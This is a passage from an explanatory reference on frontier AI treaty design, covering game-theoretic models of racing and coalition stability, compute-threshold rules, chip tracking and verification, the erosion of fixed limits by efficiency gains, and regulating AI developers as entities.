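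Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, so their results can't show what happens with ten. Other work suggests that restraint is harder among close rivals, and a frontier with more developers has more close rivals. Roussel and colleagues find that racing is most likely to dominate when two states are nearly level. In Gan's model of a pause, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

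### When one optimist is enough

Developers can cause harm without racing. Suppose ten developers want only what is good for the world, and each has to judge whether publishing a powerful model's parameters would do more good than harm. If one decides that it would, the parameters become public, whatever the other nine think. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse.

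In their model, every agent estimates the value of an action with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose the action is harmful, with a true value one standard deviation below zero. Each agent then has a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good idea. By the same formula as before, the chance that at least one agent does so is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten. Their historical example is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, which plenty of other people could have done but hadn't.

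An agent who understands the problem should act only on an estimate well above zero. In one version of the model, the right threshold is 0.54 standard deviations of the error for two agents and 1 for four. In practice, a developer that alone wants to go ahead would have to assume it is probably wrong. Few companies would do that voluntarily, so a treaty could instead require a joint decision before any irreversible release.

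*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay defending people who act alone, notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their remedy for the curse. This is a strong objection for most science and journalism, where lone dissenters have often been right, but a weaker one for irreversible global harm, because nobody would be left to record the worst cases.

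### Why large agreements are unstable

If every pair of n developers had to trust each other, there would be n(n − 1)/2 relationships. Two developers make one pair, ten make 45 and sixteen make 120. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) treats a small number of laboratories as an advantage because each can identify its partners and see violations, but every deal still needs its own legal drafting and verification. A common inspectorate reduces this work because each member deals with one body instead of all the others, though every member has to trust that body.

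Trust doesn't remove the temptation to free ride by letting others bear the burden. Economists call an agreement stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) calls these conditions internal and external stability, and attributes the usually small size of stable coalitions to free riding.

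Scott Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) gives a simple model. If z countries restrain themselves, each of them receives dz − c, where c is the cost of restraint, and every other country receives bz. Suppose there are five countries, b and d are both 3, and c is 4. A country that restrained itself alone would lose 1, so it doesn't. If two countries restrain themselves together, they gain 2 each and the three outside gain 6 each. A third country would get only 5 by joining, so it stays out. If one of the two members left, the other would stop restraining itself too and both would get nothing, so they stay in. The stable treaty therefore has two members and produces a total gain of 22, compared with 55 under full cooperation.

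The number of members depends on the ratio of c to d. In another of Barrett's examples, restraint costs 149 and each cooperating country adds 1 to everyone's payoff. All 150 countries can sustain cooperation, because if one left, the rest would gain nothing by continuing. But each gains only 1, or 150 in total. With 150 countries and the payoffs of the first example, full cooperation would be worth 66,900 in total, but only two countries would sign, because countries have no reason to join when a few others would go ahead without them.

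This bleak result doesn't always hold. The model assumes identical countries, and later theorists have found conditions under which large coalitions hold even when the gains are large. Splitting the world into several agreements doesn't obviously help. VoxEU's *global environmental problems need regional solutions* reports that with many players, Barrett's result still stands if there are two agreements instead of one. The number of stability conditions rises from three to eight, because members must also not want to switch between agreements.

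How well the result fits AI depends on the kind of danger. If each developer adds a small separate risk, every new member makes everyone a little safer, as in Barrett's model, and free riding is a serious problem. If a single holdout can cause the catastrophe, covering nine developers out of ten does little more than delay it. Each member then has a stronger reason to stay, because it knows that its departure would wreck the treaty. The same incentive keeps Barrett's larger coalitions together. It works only if every government believes in the danger, and the unilateralist's curse suggests that at least one will not.

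Barrett's model also leaves out rivalry. Besides saving the cost of restraint, as outsiders do in his model, an AI outsider could take markets from the members or gain military power over them. That makes staying out more attractive than he assumes.

### Getting enough states to join

The two-player case is the exception in this theory. In Barrett's model, two countries can always sustain full cooperation, whatever the costs, so long as both gain from it. FAO's *Chapter 4. International environmental agreements reconsidered* draws a similar conclusion for small groups and cites the four-country North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty as a success.

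Frontier AI has more than ten developers, but two states matter most. Barrett points out that where cooperation between firms is legal, they can write it into a contract that a court can enforce, so the agreement doesn't always have to be in each firm's interest. A frontier AI treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing only between governments, which can use national law to bind their developers. Negotiating state to state reduces the number of pairs of parties from as many as 120 to one. Each developer still counts separately toward the risk, and inspectors still have to visit all of them, but the US government doesn't need to trust Moonshot if it can trust or check the Chinese government's control over Moonshot.

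Two states can still fail to agree. Roussel and colleagues describe four situations, depending on how bad each state thinks a loss of control would be and how far one is ahead of the other. If both fear it enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If neither fears it enough, both race. In the third situation, each would pause if it were sure the other would too. In the fourth, the leader is worried enough to pause, but the laggard takes the chance to overtake it. Verification helps a great deal in the third situation, where the obstacle is trust, but hardly at all when neither state fears a loss of control enough to pause.

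Some writers would reduce the number of players further. *America First*, a 2026 Substack essay, argues that the United States might be able to slow AI progress alone, because coordination is needed only if China could otherwise overtake it. China's measured lag is several months, so a long pause would risk letting it do so. Goldstein and Salib, two academics, propose that the United States and China jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. This proposal does well in the race model, because merging reduces the number of teams and sharing the proceeds reduces enmity. But each government would have to fund a laboratory whose secrets the other could see.

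If a treaty needs more than two states, it can include a clause that binds nobody until enough of them have joined. A state that signs early then doesn't risk holding back alone. The clause works well when trust is the obstacle. Barrett observes that most treaties end up with more parties than their clause requires, and concludes that such clauses usually help states coordinate and seldom deter free riders.

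A treaty's conditions for entering into force matter a lot. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force because all 44 states named in it must ratify it first. Bostrom and colleagues describe this problem as the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, since one state can block what all the others want.

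If ten states each have an independent 90% chance of ratifying a treaty, there is a 35% chance that all ten will ratify and a 93% chance that at least eight will. For frontier AI, a sensible clause on entry into force might require ratification by the United States, China, and enough other states to cover a set share of the world's AI compute. Either of the two named countries could then block the treaty, which is probably unavoidable, since neither would accept limits without the other.

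Penalties for outsiders are another remedy. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade between parties and non-parties, and Barrett credits that threat with deterring free riders. He also warns that a threat works only if the countries making it would be willing to carry it out. A trade ban hurts the seller as well as the buyer, so a penalty large enough to deter outsiders may do too much harm to the countries imposing it for the threat to be credible.

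Advanced chips are unusually well suited to such a penalty. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, export-controlled nuclear goods each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A few governments could therefore cut off an outsider on their own. This would put strong pressure on a Gulf or European state that stayed out, but much less on China, which designs its own AI chips and is already subject to export controls.

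Belfield combines the penalty with a reward. Just as the Non-Proliferation Treaty entitles its members to share in civilian nuclear technology, his proposed "Secure Chips Agreement" would let states import the most advanced chips only if they had a certified system for regulating frontier AI. An international agency would handle certification, promote research and share benefits. But the chips offered as a reward are the same ones a state would need to break the rules. Sharing access to finished models would be safer, although a government that wants its own AI industry may not value this much.

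### Joining and cheating

A state or company that joins a treaty can still break the rules in secret. A model posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2026 covers both joining and cheating, and compares three choices for a developer.

| Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Join and follow the rules | V − C − hF |
| Join and cheat | V + G − H − qF |
| Stay out | 0 |

V is the value of membership, C the cost of following the rules, G the gain from cheating and H the cost of hiding it. F is the fine, or an equivalent loss such as exclusion from a market. A cheat pays it with probability q and an honest member pays it by mistake with probability h. Honest membership beats cheating if

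F > (G + C − H)/(q − h)

and beats staying out if V is greater than C + hF. A larger fine therefore helps with the first condition and hurts with the second.

The value of membership, V, rises with coverage, the share of frontier capacity that is inside the treaty and verified. In the example, V is 0.8 times coverage, so 60% coverage gives V = 0.48. The other inputs are C = 0.20, G = 0.35, H = 0.10, q = 0.50 and h = 0.06. The smallest fine that deters cheating is 1.02, and the largest that honest members will tolerate is 4.67. With a fine of 1.46, a developer will join only if coverage is above 36%.

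All these numbers are invented, so the 36% is not a target for negotiators. The model also covers only one developer making one decision, and its author claims no formal training in game theory. But the algebra is right, and it shows how the problems connect. If inspectors catch only a quarter of cheats instead of half, the minimum fine rises to 2.37. A mistaken fine would then hurt honest members more, so the coverage needed to attract them rises to 43%. If the detection rate is below about 16%, no fine can both deter cheating and attract honest members at 60% coverage. Better inspectors achieve more than harsher penalties because they deter cheats without giving honest members more to fear from a mistake.

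The threshold also means that no developer wants to join first, because at zero coverage membership brings burdens but no benefit. A clause that keeps the treaty from taking effect until enough developers have joined would solve this, and so would a benefit that members receive however few they are. In the example, that benefit would have to be worth at least 0.29.

The Forum model's most doubtful assumption is that staying out always yields zero. In Barrett's model, outsiders gain from other countries' restraint, which is why they stay out. If an outsider in the Forum model gained 0.4 times coverage, a developer would join only above 72% coverage. If the gain reached about 0.51 times coverage, the developer wouldn't join at any level. The Forum model therefore suits benefits that members can withhold from outsiders, such as chips and market access, while Barrett's suits benefits that they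 can't, such as a lower risk of extinction. An AI treaty would offer both kinds, but it probably needs plenty of benefits that members can withhold in order to attract developers.

### Leaving

States usually insist on the right to withdraw from a treaty, so each additional member is one more that might leave. If each member has a 3% chance of leaving in any year and one departure ends the treaty, a two-state treaty has a 26% chance of collapsing within five years. With ten members, the chance is 78%. A treaty can continue after a minor member leaves, but not after the United States or China does.

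Finke thinks members would most likely leave the treaty because an outsider was catching up. His example is a state that was far behind but has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The members need time to respond before it catches up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he recommends four months' notice for withdrawal. That is fairly short, since only 28% of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements were shorter or about the same.

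| Agreement | Notice required to withdraw |
|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 3 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 3 months |
| START, 1991 | 6 months |
| New START, 2010 | 3 months |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 1 year, after an initial 3 years |
| Finke's proposal for AI | 4 months |

A four-month notice period is reasonable if the outsider has to build first, but an outsider that rents existing chips can skip the construction. If it needs seven months to match the frozen frontier, a member that wants to restart in time has to detect the effort within three months and give notice at once. If it needs only 4.4 months, like the well-equipped follower in Gan's model, the member has less than two weeks to detect it. Better monitoring of chips outside the treaty would give members more time without shortening the notice period.

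Shortening the notice period would give the remaining members less time to prepare or to persuade the departing state to stay. North Korea first gave notice under the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, and reversed that decision before the period ended. However, a member acting in bad faith could prepare before giving notice. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)* proposes judging an agreement by how much the first state to defect improves its chance of winning the race. By that test, four months matters less than whether the other members could restart quickly.

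Finke proposes a five-year treaty, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. He would allow early withdrawal only for extraordinary events, and would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier.

Omitting a withdrawal clause wouldn't entirely prevent members from leaving. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally can't withdraw from a treaty that lacks one, but it may invoke a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks the sudden rise of a capable outsider could qualify. A treaty that lists that event as grounds for withdrawal and sets the notice period would at least spare its members an argument about whether leaving was legal.

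## Compute as the regulated unit

Most draft treaties for frontier AI base their rules on compute. The most detailed is the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. In September 2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the proposed limit.

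### Why designers start with compute

A regulator can estimate a training run's compute before it begins. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it exists, and by the time a test finds a dangerous ability, the developer already has the model. Cold War negotiators accepted a similar substitute in 1974, when the Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. They wanted to slow the development of bigger warheads, and a rival could estimate the size of an explosion from far away.

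A compute rule also applies to whoever holds the chips, so the treaty need not list developers. A list written in 2022 would have left out xAI, which was founded in 2023. In February 2025, xAI released Grok-3, the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in the data used in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

The chips come from very few suppliers. Scher and colleagues report that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, that two or three companies dominate the fast memory AI chips need, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of one essential machine. China's growing chip industry is a partial exception. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, could not easily sign a treaty alongside China, but there is a precedent for inspections without membership. Taiwan has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants under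 a three-way arrangement with the United States.

### The draft's rules, step by step

The draft would first give each state 120 days from the treaty taking effect to find every cluster in its territory larger than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a site declared to a new international technical body. Each state would also file a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are and keep their owners. The owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, and a broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

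The technical body would then track each new chip from the factory to its declared site. A factory that the body couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally buy chips from one another but would normally refuse to sell them to outsiders. The rules for chipmaking machines would be stricter, because a state could join, build factories and then leave. Selling a machine, even to another member, would require the consent of the whole governing council, which would at first consist of the United States and China.

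A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it saw worrying behaviour. It could also grant exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even for runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

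Inspecting this middle band would take a lot of work. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues put the number above 10²⁴ at 50 to 100 in mid-2025. So more than 200 known models fell between 10²³ and 10²⁴, not counting failed runs or anything between 10²² and 10²³. The rule would also let the US or China veto a mid-sized model in Brazil or India, which the Brazilian and Indian governments may find hard to accept.

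Since a treaty can't recall open-weight models, the draft lets people keep using existing models but bans further training of them above 10²³ FLOP.

### A threshold for audits

The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues published in March 2025 uses audits where this draft uses a ban, and the two also differ in other ways.

| | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|
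| Level of the threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP for the ban, 10²² for monitoring | National AI safety institutes decide |
| Above the threshold | No training, apart from approved exceptions | Training continues, with audits of the model and the developer |
| Who can stop a run | American or Chinese inspectors, or the technical body | The institutes, if they find the risk unacceptable |
| Duties on the owners of chips | Keep every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored site | Check who cloud customers are and report how much compute they use |
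| What counts as training | All training, including reinforcement learning | The institutes decide |

The institutes would examine a model several times during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management, as they do in other risky industries. Several other drafts let a joint international laboratory train models above the threshold, but Scholefield and colleagues make no such exception.

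The conditional treaty is easier to verify because it gives developers less reason to hide. A developer that wants a large model would have to conceal the whole run under a ban, but under the conditional treaty it can train openly and risks only the cost of the audits and a possible pause. The weak point is the auditors' independence. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may get deep access only to models from its own country, so the others would have to accept its results. The American government would have to rely on a Chinese institute to assess Chinese models, and the Chinese government on an American institute to assess American ones, even though trust is lowest for these models.

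### Finding the chips

Intelligence agencies and police would look for undeclared chips using sales records, satellite images, electricity use, whistleblowers and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. Their success would depend on the size of the cluster. The table below shows how confident Scher and colleagues are that clusters of each size would be found, and how long each would need for two training runs. The times are based on their assumptions that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, and run at half their peak speed.

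| H100s in the cluster | How easy it is to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 2 months |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 1.6 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 16 years |
| 100 | Becoming difficult | 4 months | 160 years |
| 16 | Challenging | 2 years | 1,000 years |

Anyone who secretly repeated today's largest training runs would very probably be caught. But inspectors might miss a cluster of 1,000 chips, which costs about $31 million and would break the draft's ban in under two weeks. This would matter little at first, because a model of that size would be weaker than many already in legal use, but it would matter more each year as algorithms improved.

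The 16-chip limit works well for the 10²⁴ FLOP ban, because a cluster that small would need two years to break it. But the same cluster would need only 73 days to reach 10²³ FLOP, the limit on further training of existing models, so someone could break that rule without owning enough chips to trigger an inspection. Scher and colleagues say the cluster limit might have to come down to eight chips, which would only double the time.

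Other chips may be missing from the records altogether because, as Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*, smuggled chips can leave no formal trail. States may also refuse to open military data centres. They may stockpile chips when they see a treaty coming, so slow public negotiations could make the treaty harder to enforce. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote its draft, so he is describing the weaknesses of a plan he supports.

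The danger also depends on whether someone can bring the missing chips together. The 150,000 chips in every ten million that might escape the search under Plan A could match the compute used to train Grok 4 in less than six weeks if they were in one building, but would be only a nuisance if they were scattered across thousands of offices.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once the chips are in declared sites, inspectors have to tell training from ordinary use. Training usually requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. Inspectors could therefore require slower connections between chips, which would make large training runs impractical but still let people use existing models. They could also use cameras, power meters and reruns of declared work, as other verification plans do. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the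 chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

Remote monitoring would be cheaper and less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues think that the owners of today's chips could probably get around it. They cite a 2024 estimate that robust controls inside the chips would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions available in months. More than a year later, they knew of no significant progress and still expected development to take two to five years. Fitting the controls to existing chips might take another one or two years. Until then, the draft relies on in-person inspection, which is expensive but has precedent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

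Checking that nobody is training a new model is much easier than checking that nobody is using an old one for something dangerous. Scher and colleagues could mostly set aside the second problem because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. That judgement is now more than a year old, and the treaty would leave in use every model trained before it took effect. If one of those models can do serious research, inspectors will have to look at what people ask it to do, which means reading the work of companies, laboratories and perhaps armies. Inspectors could probably verify the training ban at large sites fairly well within a few years, but there is no comparable case that they could monitor use.

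### How a fixed limit erodes

If training efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years a run of C FLOP will produce a model as capable as one that takes

C × gᵗ

today. Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. Epoch AI gives a lower range, 1.8 to 5.3. The table applies both ranges to a run that stays exactly at the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Equivalent today, after one year | Equivalent today, after two years | Years until it equals 5 × 10²⁶ today |
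|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 10.6 |
| 3 times | 3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 |
| 5.3 times | 5.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 |
| 60 times | 6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 |

Depending on which end of Barnett's range is right, a legal run after two years could be equivalent to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below today's frontier, or 3.6 × 10²⁷, about seven times the largest known run. Without knowing which, a treaty designer can't say whether the limit will hold for a decade or fail before the next American presidential election.

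The high end of these estimates is hard to believe as a steady rate, particularly under a treaty. The estimates describe years in which developers researched freely and tested ideas on very large clusters. The draft would take away the clusters and restrict research on better algorithms, so progress should slow, though how well a state can enforce restrictions on research is a separate problem. But progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A jump of that size would deliver about two years of ordinary progress at once, with little warning.

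Further training of existing models may be a bigger problem than new models trained from scratch. Models already in use were trained with up to 500 times more compute than the ban allows, and better methods of further training would improve them directly. A developer with such a method could start from an existing open-weight model instead of having to catch up with the frontier. Improvements in fine-tuning are probably the most direct way around the limits, and Scher and colleagues name them as a major risk to the agreement.

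Efficiency gains also erode the limit on unmonitored clusters. Sixteen H100s running for a year perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. If efficiency triples every year, after two years the same cluster could do what takes 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, several times the ban's current limit. To keep unmonitored clusters as harmless as they are now, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to fewer than two.

Distributed training, which spreads one run over many small sites, would make this worse, because each site might be legal on its own. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or asking internet providers and intelligence agencies to watch for such runs. He concedes that capable adversaries might evade detection by internet providers. He thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train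 a dangerous model.

### What counts as training

A limit on training compute needs a rule for what counts toward the total, and the disputed items can determine whether a training run is legal. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²³ FLOP for initial training and 4 × 10²³ FLOP for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP exceeds the 10²⁴ limit, but the model is under the limit if only initial training counts.

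Scher and colleagues define a training run broadly, as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. Their text bans any later training run above 10²³ FLOP, so the developer in the example would break the rules either way. But they say in their commentary that this lower limit is meant for models that predate the agreement. Their definitions also leave open whether the compute from several smaller runs on one model is added together. Negotiators would have to settle both points, or developers would interpret them in their own favour.

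Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own graded attempts at a task, creates difficulties for inspectors as well as lawyers. Generating the attempts can take much of the compute, and the chips do the same work as when the model answers customers. Inspectors who use chip activity to distinguish training from use will therefore find this kind of training the hardest to classify.

The precision of the arithmetic matters too, because chips can do more operations per second when each one is less precise. The draft counts either the operations performed or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts in full, so switching to 8-bit arithmetic doesn't lower a developer's count.

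The draft's training limit doesn't count the compute a model uses to reason at run time. A "reasoning" model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and it often does better the longer it works. The 400-billion-parameter model from the start of this reference needs 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for a thousand-token answer. If it writes 100,000 tokens, it uses a hundred times as much, but its training total doesn't change. The draft's entire training limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, would be enough compute for 12.5 million of these long answers.

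According to Barnett, a model that becomes dangerous only with an enormous amount of reasoning will need a large cluster, which inspectors already watch, but if a modest amount is enough, states will have to monitor use as well as training. Which case applies depends on the model, so a treaty can't settle it in advance.

Epoch AI's method of inferring compute from test scores is too inaccurate for outsiders to fill in missing compute figures. It estimated that DeepSeek-V2 had used 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, when the model had actually used 1.0 × 10²⁴, exactly the draft's limit. An accusation of cheating based on such an estimate would not be convincing, so under a treaty the figure has to come from the developer's records or from the chips.

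### How many models a threshold would catch

The number of models above a compute threshold determines how much work regulators have under a treaty that requires reports or audits, while under a ban that number should not change. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, the level in the EU's AI Act, and 10²⁶ FLOP, the level in a US export rule of January 2025.

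They start with the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1 times a year. They assign 30 to 40% of it to training models for release, and assume that the largest run each year takes between 5% and 50% of that. They divide the rest among smaller models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets, and Epoch's medians. (Epoch states its figures for the start of a year, so they appear here at the end of the year before.)

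| End of year | Above 10²⁵, Kumar and Manning | Above 10²⁶, Kumar and Manning | Above 10²⁶, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | About 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | – |
| 2029 | – | – | Over 200 |

The two forecasts are close for 2026, but Epoch AI expects the count to reach about 80 models a year earlier than Kumar and Manning do. Both use Epoch's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The database misses many models well below the frontier, so as the frontier moves past a fixed threshold, the counts for that threshold are more likely to be too low than too high. Epoch also counts a model and its later variants as one model, while a regulator might count them separately.

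Only a partial check of the forecasts is possible so far. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP stops in mid-2025, when it had 33. Kumar and Manning's medians are 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, so 33 is almost exactly halfway. Epoch had estimates for only two models above 10²⁶ FLOP, Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. That is a little below the pace of either forecast, though several developers had disclosed too little for an estimate.

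Kumar and Manning expect two models above 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026, with a range of zero to five. In September the largest known run was still Grok 4, at half that level, so the known count of zero was within the range. But the record had barely moved since Grok-3's 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025, which is surprising because Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. Developers may have stopped disclosing their largest runs, which would make public counts unreliable, or they may be putting more of their compute into other things, which would make training compute a poorer guide to what a model can do.

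A relative threshold would keep the number of regulated models steady. If the rule covers every new model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of about 6 to 35. Their medians for the fixed 10²⁵ threshold imply roughly 48 new models in 2028.

But a relative threshold rises with the frontier. Measured against Grok 4, it would now be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the largest run grows five times a year, the threshold will be 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP in two years. If efficiency also triples each year, a model just below that threshold will be exempt even though it is as capable as one that takes about 10²⁸ FLOP today, more than 20 times Grok 4's training compute. A relative threshold suits a regulator who wants to watch the leaders with a fixed number of staff, but not a treaty meant to keep everyone below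 a dangerous level, because that level doesn't rise with the frontier.

### Lower the limit, or use it as a filter

Defenders of compute thresholds know that the thresholds erode, and most proposals include some way to revise them. Scholefield and colleagues describe one draft under which members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. They also report Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's view that reviews may be needed every couple of months. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China accepted it.

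Frequent reviews of a compute limit help a great deal if progress is slow. If efficiency triples each year, a fixed limit allows about 20% more effective compute after two months. If efficiency grows 60-fold each year, the effective compute allowed doubles between reviews held every two months.

The limit also can't be lowered indefinitely. To offset two years of progress at the slow end of Barnett's range, it would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which a legal, unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s can reach in 81 days. At the fast end, it would have to fall to 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 can reach in just over three days. No inspectorate could find every chip, and Scher and colleagues say that monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable even if it worked. Lowering the limit can therefore offset progress for years if progress is slow, but for months if it is fast.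 The draft restricts research to keep progress slow.

The other reply is to use the compute threshold only to select models for audit. Scholefield and colleagues call it an "initial filter", with audits then used to determine which of the selected models are dangerous. Wrongly flagging a harmless model would do less harm under this approach, because its developer would face an audit rather than a ban. Regulators could also set the threshold low and clear most models after a brief review, if they had enough staff.

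The filter does not catch capable models trained with less compute than the threshold. DeepSeek's R1, one of the strongest models of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a filter at 10²⁵ would have let it through unexamined. Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes add parameter count, training data quality and expected capabilities as measures to catch such models. But parameter count largely tracks compute, data quality has no standard measure, and expected capabilities are what regulators couldn't predict in the first place.

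## The developer as the regulated unit

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI laws should cover companies, and that the trigger should be a fact about the company, such as its annual spending on AI research. It argues from cases like that of SB 1047, a California bill that would have regulated models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI announced o1-mini, a small model that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

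### Why regulate the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly argue that much of the danger doesn't come from any one model. A developer might guard a training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own powerful models. Or it might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. A rule about the properties of models would not cover either failure.

Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Suppose one of a developer's models is a very capable agent with no secret information about pathogens, and another is much weaker but has that information. Each might pass a safety test on its own, but anyone with access to both could do serious harm.

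A rule for companies also covers models they never release to the public. A developer could use such a model to trade on financial markets or to help build its next model. For this reason, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a US federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts internal use as deployment.

American law already regulates medicines as products and banks as institutions. A regulator approves each drug, because its maker rarely does anything that makes a pill more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Regulators supervise banks continuously, because a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, since their products change constantly and depend on monitoring after release.

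Regulating companies also avoids the need to define a "new" model. Developers fine-tune old models, combine them and wrap them in new software, so any definition would either catch trivial updates or miss important ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered developer could report at fixed intervals on major new capabilities in anything it is training, storing or running, and report risky decisions as it makes them. They are wary of regulation that applies only once a developer finds dangerous capabilities, because it would give developers a reason to stop looking.

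Regulating developers suits duties to report, test and guard secrets. It is less helpful for a treaty that would halt development, because a size limit means little when applied to a company. The treaty would have to limit the company's spending or ban some of its research, and a research ban is much harder to verify than the number of chips.

### A billion-dollar trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample definitions of covered research and covered developers. Covered research is any activity intended to develop or train advanced models on large and varied data, with the "express or foreseeable aim" of giving them broad abilities comparable to human cognition or better. A covered developer is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on such research in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. They stress that this is only an illustration, and that a legislature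 could choose another amount or count only spending on compute.

The wording about plans would cover a well-funded company in its first year, before it has any accounts to inspect. A company can deny having a plan, but it can't easily rent tens of thousands of chips without signing a contract, which would be evidence of one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this trigger to need less updating than a compute threshold, because the leading companies and their spending change more slowly than their models do. They seem to be right about the companies but wrong about the spending. Anthropic's annualized spending on compute and infrastructure rose about ninetyfold between 2023 and the third quarter of 2026. A $1 billion trigger would probably have missed Anthropic in 2023, when it was already a leading developer, and may now cover companies that are far from the frontier.

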